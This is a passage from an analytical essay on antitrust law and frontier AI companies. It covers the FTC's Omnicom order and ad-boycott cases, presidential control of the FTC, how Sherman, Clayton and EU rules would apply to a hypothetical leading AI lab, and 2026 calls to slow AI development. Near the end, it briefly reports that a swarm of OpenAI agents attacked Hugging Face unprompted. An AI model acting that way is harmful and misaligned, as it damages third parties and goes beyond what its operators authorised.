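The remedy was more unusual. For ten years, Omnicom may not steer advertising towards or away from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoints, or refuse a client's request to advertise with a publisher for that reason. It also may not turn away advertisers because of their views, or use lists that exclude publishers on political grounds. A client can still decide where its own advertisements go and give Omnicom its own list. The FTC (2025) made the order final in September 2025 by two votes to none, with one commissioner recused. The final order added a compliance monitor and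 required the client's instructions to be "express and individualized".

Ferguson said that the order prohibited only collusion and ready-made exclusion lists. But according to the FTC's analysis, the bans apply whether Omnicom acts "unilaterally or in concert with other companies". Omnicom would therefore break the order if it decided by itself not to work for an extremist party, even though that decision would not normally break antitrust law. The FTC could reply that several advertising agencies can easily make identical decisions look independent, and that a court may forbid some lawful conduct to prevent an unlawful agreement. That might justify the ban on shared lists, but it is harder to see how Omnicom's choice of clients would help it organise a boycott of publishers.

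Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that the FTC had little concrete evidence of collusion. It points out that the claims came from a Republican-led committee and from lawsuits by Elon Musk, owner of the social network X. It also argues that advertisers, not agencies, decide where their advertisements appear, and that the FTC ignored the merger's more likely effects on fees, rebates and innovation. The order does not stop the roughly 1,500 agencies inside Omnicom from coordinating with one another. Public Knowledge (2025) also told the FTC in its formal comment that the order violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

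Whether the First Amendment protects an advertising boycott depends partly on why the ad agencies took part. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi because its aims were political. In 1990 it allowed the FTC to act against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the government paid them more. The FTC made its case more like the 1990 one by alleging that ad agencies boycott together to avoid a commercial disadvantage. Omnicom had little reason to contest this, since doing so would have delayed a $13.5 billion merger.

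### The wider advertising campaign

One court did consider a similar theory when X sued the World Federation of Advertisers and several large companies, alleging that they organised a boycott after Musk bought the platform. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026), she held that X had not shown harm from an antitrust violation, even if it had lost revenue. TechSpot quotes her as writing that the nature of the alleged conspiracy "does not state an antitrust claim".

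Her ruling did not bind the FTC, which does not have to prove the kind of injury that private plaintiffs must show. On 15 April the FTC and a group of states accused three more agency groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding since 2018 on common "brand safety" standards. Such standards keep advertisements away from content that might embarrass the advertiser, and the complaint alleged that the agencies had used theirs to target misinformation. The law firm Proskauer noted that the case combined an ordinary Sherman Act conspiracy claim with concerns about suppressing viewpoints.

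WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled, and the FTC later proposed a similar order for Havas, the last of the six groups. All six, including Interpublic, which Omnicom absorbed, have accepted or agreed to restrictions without a trial on whether they colluded. Agreements among competitors on what to boycott can break the law, and the FTC may have been right about some of these. But the settlements changed the politics of a whole industry's advertising without the FTC having to prove that any agreement was illegal.

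### The Media Matters investigation

Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, reported in November 2023 that advertisements for well-known brands were appearing beside antisemitic posts on X. On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent the group a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena, as part of its inquiry into advertising boycotts. Media Matters sued the FTC on 23 June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

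The FTC wanted the group's budgets and regular financial statements, and its communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation. It also wanted every analysis of digital advertising that the group had conducted or paid for, with the data and code needed to reproduce it. An investigator looking for a secret boycott could use some of this material. But a small organisation might stop criticising a company if its criticism led to demands like these.

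Media Matters argued that the FTC was punishing it for its reporting. The FTC rejected a similar complaint from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and denied retaliating against it. The FTC explained that a retaliation claim must show that the target engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the government's action.

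In August 2025 a federal district judge in Washington found that Media Matters would probably prove retaliation, and blocked the demand while the case continued. The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, to lift the block during its appeal. The court refused in October. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* reports that the judges split two to one, with Judge Justin Walker, a Trump appointee, dissenting. The majority thought the FTC had not shown it was likely to win. In its order, the majority also recounted Ferguson's earlier promises about the "radical left" and advertiser boycotts.

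That October order is the latest ruling in the case. *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026) reports that the judges "tore into" the FTC's lawyer at a hearing on the appeal itself on 13 April 2026. The FTC then withdrew its demands to Media Matters, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the FTC did so after settling what it described as related claims against the agencies. Media Matters (2026) says the FTC wanted to avoid losing the appeal. Under its settlement with Media Matters, the FTC promised never to send the group a substantially similar demand and confirmed that the group was not a target of any investigation.

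The courts protected Media Matters, but they have so far left the restrictions on the advertising agencies in place. MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* points out that the final Omnicom order covers viewpoints about "the veracity of news reporting", so it could discourage Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard challenged that condition and argued its appeal on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked its lawyer what harm the FTC had caused. No decision had been reported by early December. NewsGuard has a harder case than Media Matters because the order binds Omnicom, which agreed to it. The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* describes a shift from direct demands for documents to indirect pressure through the agencies.

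### Who controls the FTC

In March 2025 President Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC's statute let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he accused them of none of these. The firings left only Republicans to vote on the Omnicom order.

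Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld the same restriction after Franklin Roosevelt fired a conservative commissioner. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The FTC writes binding rules, judges some cases itself and sues companies on behalf of the United States, and he counted all of these as executive power.

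The ruling lets the president decide which competition cases the FTC brings, drops or settles, though what the FTC has to prove in those cases hasn't changed. The president already controlled the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, as the HPE settlement showed, so both federal enforcers now answer to the White House. The president also controls the commissioners who decide cases that the FTC hears in-house, although a company that loses can appeal to a court.

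Roberts argued that presidential control makes government more accountable, because voters know whom to blame when officials use their power badly. This is a serious argument, since independent, unelected commissioners who decided which companies were too powerful for democracy would have great political power of their own.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about where it might lead. He wrote that a business out of favour with the president's party might survive an investigation by one agency, then face an FTC rule against one of its established practices and a prosecution under a new financial regulation. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that agencies whose leaders lack protection from removal could be used to punish political enemies and reward allies.

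According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress could respond by taking back some of the FTC's powers, requiring a minimum number of commissioners before the agency acts, or requiring a larger majority that would normally include a member of the other party. The president could veto any such law. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld protection from removal for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's distinct history. But the majority's reasoning leaves little room for a competition enforcer with the same protection, unless the enforcer gives up the power to sue.

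### A political mandate in the president's hands

Congress could in theory let the FTC act against any company whose political power threatened self-government. The agency might then be able to act against an AI company that nobody could accuse of raising prices or excluding rivals. But it would no longer need a competition theory like the one it had to construct for Omnicom, and courts would lose much of what they can check.

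The FTC could influence a company without winning a case. An AI developer that needed approval for an acquisition might agree to change how its chatbot answered questions about immigration or elections, just as Omnicom agreed to change how it placed advertisements. Users might never learn why the answers had changed. The developer would have a First Amendment defence, but it would have to go to court to use it, as Media Matters did. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still bring their own cases, though attorneys general have political loyalties too, and several joined the FTC against the advertising agencies.

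A mandate would be most useful before a company became too strong to control, since a company that could defy the courts could also ignore an antitrust judgment. But the government would then still be much stronger than the company, and could use the threat of a case to take over the company's influence. Many observers think China did roughly this with Alibaba, without needing a political offence in the statute.

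The opposite danger is that the government would do nothing. A leading AI company might use its persuasive systems to help the president, or give his campaign better tools than it gave his opponents. Together they would be more dangerous than the company alone, because neither would have much reason to restrain the other. FTC commissioners bringing a case would know that the president who benefited could fire them.

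## A leading AI company tested against today's statutes

A hypothetical American company has an AI system eight months ahead of any rival's. It gained this lead through its own research, without buying a competitor or signing an exclusive contract. It sells its older models to satisfied customers at low prices that keep falling. It keeps the newest model for its own staff, who use it to speed up their research, look for flaws in other people's software and advise friendly politicians.

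This company, called the leader below, is hypothetical. It is a deliberately hard case because there is no cartel, merger or overcharge for an enforcer to attack.

### How long today's leads are

An eight-month lead would be long by the public record. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best downloadable models with the best ones that companies sell but keep on their own computers. On 3 December 2026, the top model for sale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on an index that combines many tests. The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

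An enforcer would need to know the gap between the best company and its nearest commercial rival, which neither figure quite measures. That gap may be shorter than three months, because several companies sell models that nobody can download. It may also be longer, since companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out. A company that keeps its strongest system private also hides the size of its lead, and an enforcer might need a subpoena to measure it.

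### A market for something nobody can buy

Section 2 of the Sherman Act bans monopolisation. Under *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), a violation requires both monopoly power and exclusionary conduct. The Supreme Court made an exception for power that a company gains through a better product, business skill or luck.

A court defines a market by asking which products buyers would accept as substitutes. In the current case against Google, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) defends treating general search engines as a distinct market, arguing that no specialised site can answer questions on every subject and link to the rest of the web. Google handled nearly 90 per cent of American queries in that market in 2020, and Microsoft's Bing handled 6 per cent. The service was free to users, so a low price does not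 rule out monopoly power.

An enforcer could argue in the same way for a market in advanced general-purpose models, but the leader would probably have a modest share of it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that use of such models is spread across about a dozen providers, with a concentration index near 1,150, which is what nine companies of roughly equal size would produce. A leader with 30 per cent of sales would have less than the 33 per cent that Judge Hand thought too little in *Alcoa*.

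The enforcer would therefore want a market that includes the unreleased model, and two recent decisions help a little. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected a lower court's rule that an antitrust market can never include a product that nobody sells or licenses, in that case the iPhone's operating system. The same year, the Fifth Circuit accepted a market for blood tests that screen for many cancers, although only one was on sale and the others were still in development.

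Both markets had current or expected customers. People who bought an iPhone got the operating system with it, and the companies developing cancer tests planned to sell them. Nobody outside the leading AI company uses its best model, so there are no buyers whose choices could show which products are substitutes, and no price that the company could raise. *Alcoa* doesn't help much either, because although Hand counted the ingot that Alcoa used itself, Alcoa also sold the same metal to other manufacturers.

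An enforcer would find it easier to look at what the leader does with the model. If the company used it to test banks' software for flaws and won 80 per cent of that work, the enforcer could define a market for security testing and show that the company had a high share of it. This approach is harder to apply to political uses, because a company that gives a candidate free advice about voters has not sold anything and may have no competitors in doing so.

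### Growth by research

Even if the enforcer proved a relevant market and a high share, it would still have to prove exclusionary conduct. Google's defence rests on the *Grinnell* exception. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) argues for Google that people use its search engine "because they want to, not because they're forced to". According to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, the company told the appeals court it had won "fair and square".

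The Justice Department does not dispute that a company may win that way. Its case against Google relies on the company's contracts. By 2021 Google was paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies $26.3 billion a year, mostly to be the default search engine on their products, and the exclusive agreements covered about half of American queries. Rivals lost users whose clicks would have helped them improve. The department argues that even the best product and price would not have entitled Google to hobble its rivals with such terms. The leading AI company has no contracts like these, and without them the government's case against Google would rest only on the popularity of its search engine.

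An enforcer might instead argue that the leader is excluding others by refusing to share its best model. The main obstacle is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon, the local telephone company in New York, to let competitors use parts of its network. A law firm that bought service from one of those competitors alleged that Verizon was filling the competitors' orders badly to drive away their customers. The Supreme Court threw out the claim. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that forced sharing can reduce the incentive to invest, both for the monopolist and for rivals who could build their own alternatives. He added that it makes judges set prices and terms, which they do poorly.

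Scalia noted that Verizon did not sell the parts at issue to the public and that they existed "only deep within the bowels of Verizon". This description also fits an unreleased AI model fairly well. He contrasted the parts with the product in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), where a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, had ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell him its tickets even at full retail price. The Court thought the refusal made sense only as a way to hurt him, and found a violation.

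*Aspen* would matter if the leader had once sold access to its best model and then cut off customers who became competitors. A maker of coding tools that had paid the normal price for two years could at least bring a claim, though it would be a difficult one. *Trinko* places *Aspen* at or near the outer limit of liability, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit rejected a claim by state attorneys general that Facebook had unlawfully stopped apps on its platform from copying its main features.

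The leader's low prices would probably not support an antitrust claim either, since *Brooke Group* requires prices below cost. AI companies lose a lot of money, but they spend much of it on research and new models, and courts usually compare the price with the cost of serving customers. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion running its models for users, against more than $13 billion of expected revenue in 2025. On those figures, its prices covered the cost of serving customers.

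Attempted monopolisation looks more promising because it does not require a monopoly yet. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), a dispute over a shock-absorbing material used in shoes and sports equipment, the Supreme Court listed what a plaintiff must show:

- predatory or anticompetitive conduct
- a specific intent to monopolise
- a dangerous probability of achieving monopoly power

The lower courts had inferred a danger of monopoly from the defendants' bad behaviour alone. The Supreme Court reversed them because nobody had defined a market or examined the defendants' power in it. An internal memo in which the leading AI company's chief executive hoped it would be "the last AI company" would be useful evidence of intent. But ambition is normal in business, and the enforcer would still need to prove anticompetitive conduct.

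### An exclusive contract for chips

A small change in the facts would create a case against the leading company. Suppose it signs a five-year contract with a chip designer that supplies 60 per cent of the processors used to train advanced AI, and the contract forbids the designer to sell to other AI developers. Buying many chips because it needs them would be ordinary business, but barring the designer from supplying rivals is a familiar kind of exclusionary conduct.

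Section 3 of the Clayton Act bans exclusive contracts for goods when the contracts may substantially lessen competition, and the enforcer would not have to prove that the leader is a monopolist. The court would ask how much of the chip supply the leader's rivals had lost, for how long, and whether they could buy elsewhere. The leader might reply that the contract secured its supply and persuaded the designer to build more capacity. In the Google case, the judge rejected several such justifications, including device security, because Google could not show that they required exclusivity.

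Berin, Suzor and Cerione's *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* describes a similar argument in a class action that ChatGPT subscribers filed against Microsoft in October 2025. The subscribers alleged that Microsoft's exclusive cloud-computing deal with OpenAI restricted the computing power available for ChatGPT, raising its price and lowering its quality.

Chips are also a more concentrated business than models. On Akimitsu's figures, the advanced packaging of AI processors scores 8,100 on the concentration index, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, meaning a single company makes them all. He considers these layers beyond the reach of antitrust because they are under foreign or state control. But an American court could forbid an American AI company from signing an exclusive contract with a Taiwanese factory, even if it could not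 easily break up the factory itself.

As in the Standard Oil case, military concerns might lead the government to sue, but the court would decide only whether the contract harmed competition.

### Buying a rival

Section 7 of the Clayton Act does not cover the leading company's growth through research, but it applies as soon as the company offers to buy a competitor.

Take a market with five AI companies whose shares are 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, the leader having the largest. On the index from the HPE case, this market scores:

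30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 2,250

Three possible mergers would have these effects:

| Merger | Added to the index | New index | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two smallest companies | 2 × 15 × 10 = 300 | 2,550 | 25% |
| The leader and the smallest company | 2 × 30 × 10 = 600 | 2,850 | 40% |
| The leader and a laboratory with no sales | 0 | 2,250 | 30% |

The 2023 guidelines presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points to the concentration index and brings the total above 1,800. The first two mergers are well past both thresholds, though the companies could try to rebut the presumption. The FTC's present chairman kept those guidelines when he took over. Much depends on the choice of market. Akimitsu puts the index for use of AI models at 1,150, and a merger of two companies with 10 per cent each would bring it only to 1,350, below the 1,800 threshold.

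The third merger might be the most dangerous, since a laboratory with nothing to sell could have the only research team capable of catching up. Yet the merger would not change the index. The guidelines have separate provisions for a dominant company that buys an emerging threat and for a merger that removes a likely entrant to the market. An enforcer using either provision has to persuade a judge of what would happen without the merger, which is harder than calculating the index from market shares.

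Companies can also combine without an ordinary takeover. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI developer, and paid to license its models. Britain's competition authority decided this counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Section 7 also covers purchases of minority stakes, which is how Microsoft, Amazon and Google invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. In a January 2025 report on those partnerships, FTC staff described ways the cloud companies might gain influence or limit other developers' access to computing power, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

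One practical advantage of a merger case is that the enforcer can ask for an injunction before the deal closes. According to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*, the FTC now brings all its merger challenges in federal court, so a judge would decide the case instead of the agency's commissioners.

### Innovation, security and the army as a customer

The consumer welfare standard counts innovation and quality as well as price, so it can cover more of the leader's conduct than many people assume. If the leader bought its nearest rival and closed one of two competing research programmes, AI users might lose a better model two years later even if today's prices stayed the same. The cancer-test ruling accepted a similar argument from the FTC, that the main supplier of gene-sequencing machines could slow down other test developers once it owned one itself.

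Competition law can treat security as part of a product's quality. A bank that pays for an AI system wants one that does not leak its records or obey instructions hidden in an email. If a dominant company faced less competition and let its safeguards decline, the bank would get a worse product at the same price. But this covers only customers' security. A hospital that never bought the system is outside the market, even if a criminal uses the system to take down the hospital's computers.

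The government is also a buyer, and the guidelines let an enforcer define a market around customers whom sellers can treat differently from the rest. If only three AI companies had clearance to run models on secret military networks, for instance, a merger of two of them could be unlawful even if dozens of companies competed for other customers. The FTC took a similar view in 2022 when it sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Aerojet Rocketdyne, which it described as the last independent American supplier of key missile propulsion systems. Lockheed abandoned the deal. The Clayton Act also lets the federal government claim three times its losses if an antitrust violation makes it overpay.

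None of this would help with generals who hesitate to criticise a company because they cannot fight without it.

### The FTC's wider power

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition", is the most vaguely worded of the three statutes, so it appeals to anyone who wants competition law to do more.

The strongest support for this view comes from *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972). The company supplied stamps that shops gave customers to exchange for household goods, and it had tried to stop other businesses from trading in the stamps. The Supreme Court compared the FTC to a court of equity and said that it could consider public values beyond those in the antitrust laws. Self-government seems to be one. But the Court did not uphold the FTC's order, because the FTC had not explained why the conduct was unfair apart from its effect on competition. In 1994 Congress also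 limited the half of section 5 that protects consumers from "unfair" practices, so that public policy can no longer be the main basis for finding a practice unfair.

Appeals courts then narrowed the competition half. *Official Airline Guides v. FTC* (1980) concerned the dominant publisher of flight schedules, which listed small commuter airlines less favourably than large ones. The publisher was not an airline and gained nothing by weakening some of them. The Second Circuit set aside the FTC's order, fearing that the agency could otherwise tell any monopolist how to treat businesses in an industry where the monopolist did not compete. An AI company that gave one party's candidates better tools than the other's would be in much the same position as the publisher, since it does not run for office. In 1984 the same court ruled that the FTC could condemn companies that had acted independently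 only with evidence that they had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked a legitimate business reason.

The FTC's reading of section 5 has changed with its leaders. A 2015 statement tied the section to consumer welfare, but the FTC (2021) withdrew it. In November 2022, under Lina Khan, the agency issued a new statement saying it would use its "full statutory authority". The new statement covers conduct that is coercive, exploitative, exclusionary or similar and that tends to harm competitive conditions. Under it, the FTC would not always have to define a market or prove actual harm. Khan, in *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*, argued that in 1914 Congress created new law as well as a new agency. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, in *What Does the New Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Mean for Antitrust?*, objects that the statement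 abandons both the consumer welfare standard and the usual weighing of a practice's effects.

The statement outlasted Khan's time as chair. Heather, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged Khan's successors to revoke it, and the Chamber's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) was still proposing a new approach that April. Whether the statement is revoked matters less than this attention suggests, because a policy statement does not bind a court. The statement also applies only to methods *of competition*. The leader's secrecy about its best model might just qualify if it were meant to keep rivals from catching up, but the company's advice to politicians would not.

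A bolder FTC would face the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court used in 2022 to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's power over carbon emissions. Under the doctrine, an agency that claims authority over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear words from Congress. Deciding which AI companies are too powerful for a democracy would surely be such a matter, and "unfair methods of competition" would not be clear enough. The doctrine threatens general rules more than single cases. In 2024, a court in Texas struck down an FTC rule banning agreements that stop workers from joining competitors, and the agency later dropped its appeal. The president also now controls the FTC, so the White House could decide how to use a broad reading of section 5.

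### The European rules

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, but they may lawfully become dominant and grow through research. The article is stricter than American law in some ways. The EU's Court of Justice presumes that a company with about half of a market is dominant, and says dominant companies have a "special responsibility" not to weaken competition further. The treaty's examples of abuse include unfair prices and limiting "technical development to the prejudice of consumers".

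That last phrase seems to describe a company that hides its best model, but the court has been cautious about requiring companies to share. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger one's home-delivery network. The court held that a refusal is abusive only if it would probably eliminate all competition from the company asking, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable. A rival that is eight months behind and still selling models would struggle to show that the leader's model is indispensable.

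The result might differ if the leader had already opened its system to others. Google refused to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its dashboard software. In 2025 the court held that the app's maker did not have to show that access to Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had designed the platform for outside apps. European law therefore protects a business that depends on an open AI platform more than *Trinko* does, but gives about as little protection to one that wants access to a closed model.

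The Digital Markets Act of 2022 requires neither market definition nor proof of harm. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it has annual sales of at least €7.5 billion in the EU or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users there, for three years running. Gatekeepers must then follow a list of rules, such as a ban on favouring their own products in rankings. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide sales, or 20 per cent for a repeated breach, and the European Commission can order structural changes after systematic violations.

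The EU's Digital Markets Act is the closest thing in force to a law triggered by size. But it applies to listed services, including search engines, virtual assistants, operating systems and cloud computing, and AI models as such are not on the list. A popular chatbot might count as a search engine or a virtual assistant. The leading company's private model has no outside users, so no threshold would ever apply to it. The Act's gatekeeper rules also concern fair access for businesses and users, so a company could obey all of them while helping one side win an election.

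### What dividing a lab would involve

If an enforcer proved a violation, perhaps through the chip contract, it could ask a court to break up the leader. In the Google case, Judge Amit Mehta applied a rule from the Microsoft litigation that a more drastic remedy needs a stronger causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. He found the link strong enough to justify more than a ban on the contracts, but not strong enough to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The leader would have a stronger argument against a breakup than Google did, because eight months of its own research came before the contract.

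Judges are also reluctant to split companies that did not grow by merger. In 1953, Judge Charles Wyzanski refused to divide the United Shoe Machinery Corporation into three because he saw no way to split its one main factory and one laboratory into viable parts. The D.C. Circuit raised the same difficulty in 2001 when it threw out an order to break up Microsoft.

An AI lab is easier to divide in one respect and harder in another. Its most valuable asset is a file containing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A court could give each of two successor companies a complete copy, which nobody could do with a factory. The companies would start out equal, and customers could choose between them.

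If a breakup order gave the model weights to both successor companies, each would have to protect them from foreign intelligence services with only part of the original security staff. A thief would need to succeed against only one of the companies. If the model was good at hacking, the order would also give a second board of directors control over it. Giving the weights to only one successor would avoid these problems, but that successor would keep the original company's lead.

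Computers cannot be copied, so each successor would get about half of them. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a lab with half the computers would reach its next level roughly eight months later than the undivided company, a delay equal to the leader's entire advantage. This calculation is rough, since the successors might waste less or find better methods. Still, it suggests that a break-up could end the lead mainly by slowing the leader, and whether that made the country safer would depend on who was second.

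The Google decree offers a milder approach. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, it bans exclusive contracts for search and the Gemini AI app, and requires Google to share some of its search data with rivals. Rivals qualify only if they meet security and privacy standards, on which a technical committee advises. A court that ordered an AI company to license a model could attach similar conditions. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) argues that Mehta should not have imposed duties to deal or extended the remedies to AI markets that were not at issue in the trial. If the appeals court agrees, remedies against AI companies will become narrower.

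### Six years of litigation

The Google case also gives an idea of how long a section 2 case takes. PPC Land and Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) supply several of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The Justice Department and a group of states sue |
| August 2024 | Mehta rules that Google broke section 2 |
| September 2025 | He chooses the remedies and refuses to order the sale of Chrome |
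| December 2025 | He enters a final judgment with remedies lasting six years |
| January and February 2026 | Google appeals, and the government cross-appeals |
| October 2026 | The government files its last brief, with no date yet for the hearing |

The best downloadable model trailed commercial models of the same level by 93 days. By December 2026, the case had lasted about 24 times that long. ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued. By the time Mehta chose his remedies, he was treating AI companies as a potential threat to Google's dominance and as possible recipients of its data. The Justice Department warns in its brief that "a competitive window may close" if Google can keep using its monopoly profits against AI companies.

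Delay can also defeat a case. The FTC sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 a judge ruled that the agency had to prove a current monopoly, and that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube. A lead in AI could also disappear before trial. Competition would have returned, but that would not help if the company had used its eight months in the lead to make itself hard to remove.

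Progress may now be speeding up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. At that pace, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

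That last figure matters most for the leader, because a company that keeps its best model for its own researchers may be using its lead to extend it. If the leader doubled its pace and its rivals did not speed up, its lead would grow each year by a year of progress at the old rate. Rivals have AI tools too, so the real effect would be smaller. An enforcer would also struggle to detect a leader extending its lead this way. Anthropic had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed from the published report, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". Companies may lawfully keep such information from competitors.

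A court can act sooner by granting a preliminary injunction, but the enforcer must show early on that it will probably win. Enforcers can often show this for a planned merger, but they could not for the leading company, because its only conduct is research.

### The argument for leaving a lead alone

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, think enforcers should welcome these obstacles. They are responding to Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who warn that AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question costs little, much as laying a railway line costs more than running another train on it. Users also produce data that could improve the model and attract more users.

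Goldstein and Salib reply that trailing companies catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model for just over $5 million, although critics say this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind it. Data from users also matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

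Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power is useful. They draw on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for explaining how innovation drives growth, to argue that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but can still profit from their inventions. A few months of high profits before competitors catch up may be close to ideal. Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they write, the best response might be "nothing, at least for now".

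Raschka's figures support the claim that followers quickly catch up with models that are on sale. The argument is weaker for a model the leader never releases, because followers have little to copy when they can't buy the product and test it. And while a few months of high prices are tolerable, a few months in which only one company can break into most of the world's computers may not be.

In one scenario that Goldstein and Salib sketch for 2045, the four largest AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition keeps their profit margins to about 1 per cent. The essay calls these companies "immensely powerful" even though they have no market power. An American enforcer who sued one of them over that power under section 2 of the Sherman Act would fail at the first element, monopoly power.

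## The 2026 calls to slow AI and the request for an antitrust exemption

An enforcer cannot win a case against a leading AI company just by showing that its power endangers society. Under the same rule, an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can be illegal however good the reason. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of several leading AI companies said that AI development should slow down for society's sake, and customers sued the companies on this basis.

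### An essay, three replies and a lawsuit

Anthropic raised the idea in June, when its research institute published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Nicholas Felstead, 2026) recounts that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought pausing alone would only change which company was in front.

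On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators and wanted every leading company to do the same. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and conceded that some of this would be "legally challenging".

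Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals the same day. Amodei had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

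Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged offence as "publicly agreeing" to slow down. The subscribers argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December.

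Some senators had already tried to put an AI antitrust exemption into a defence bill, Gold (2026) reported that month in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both stricter safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

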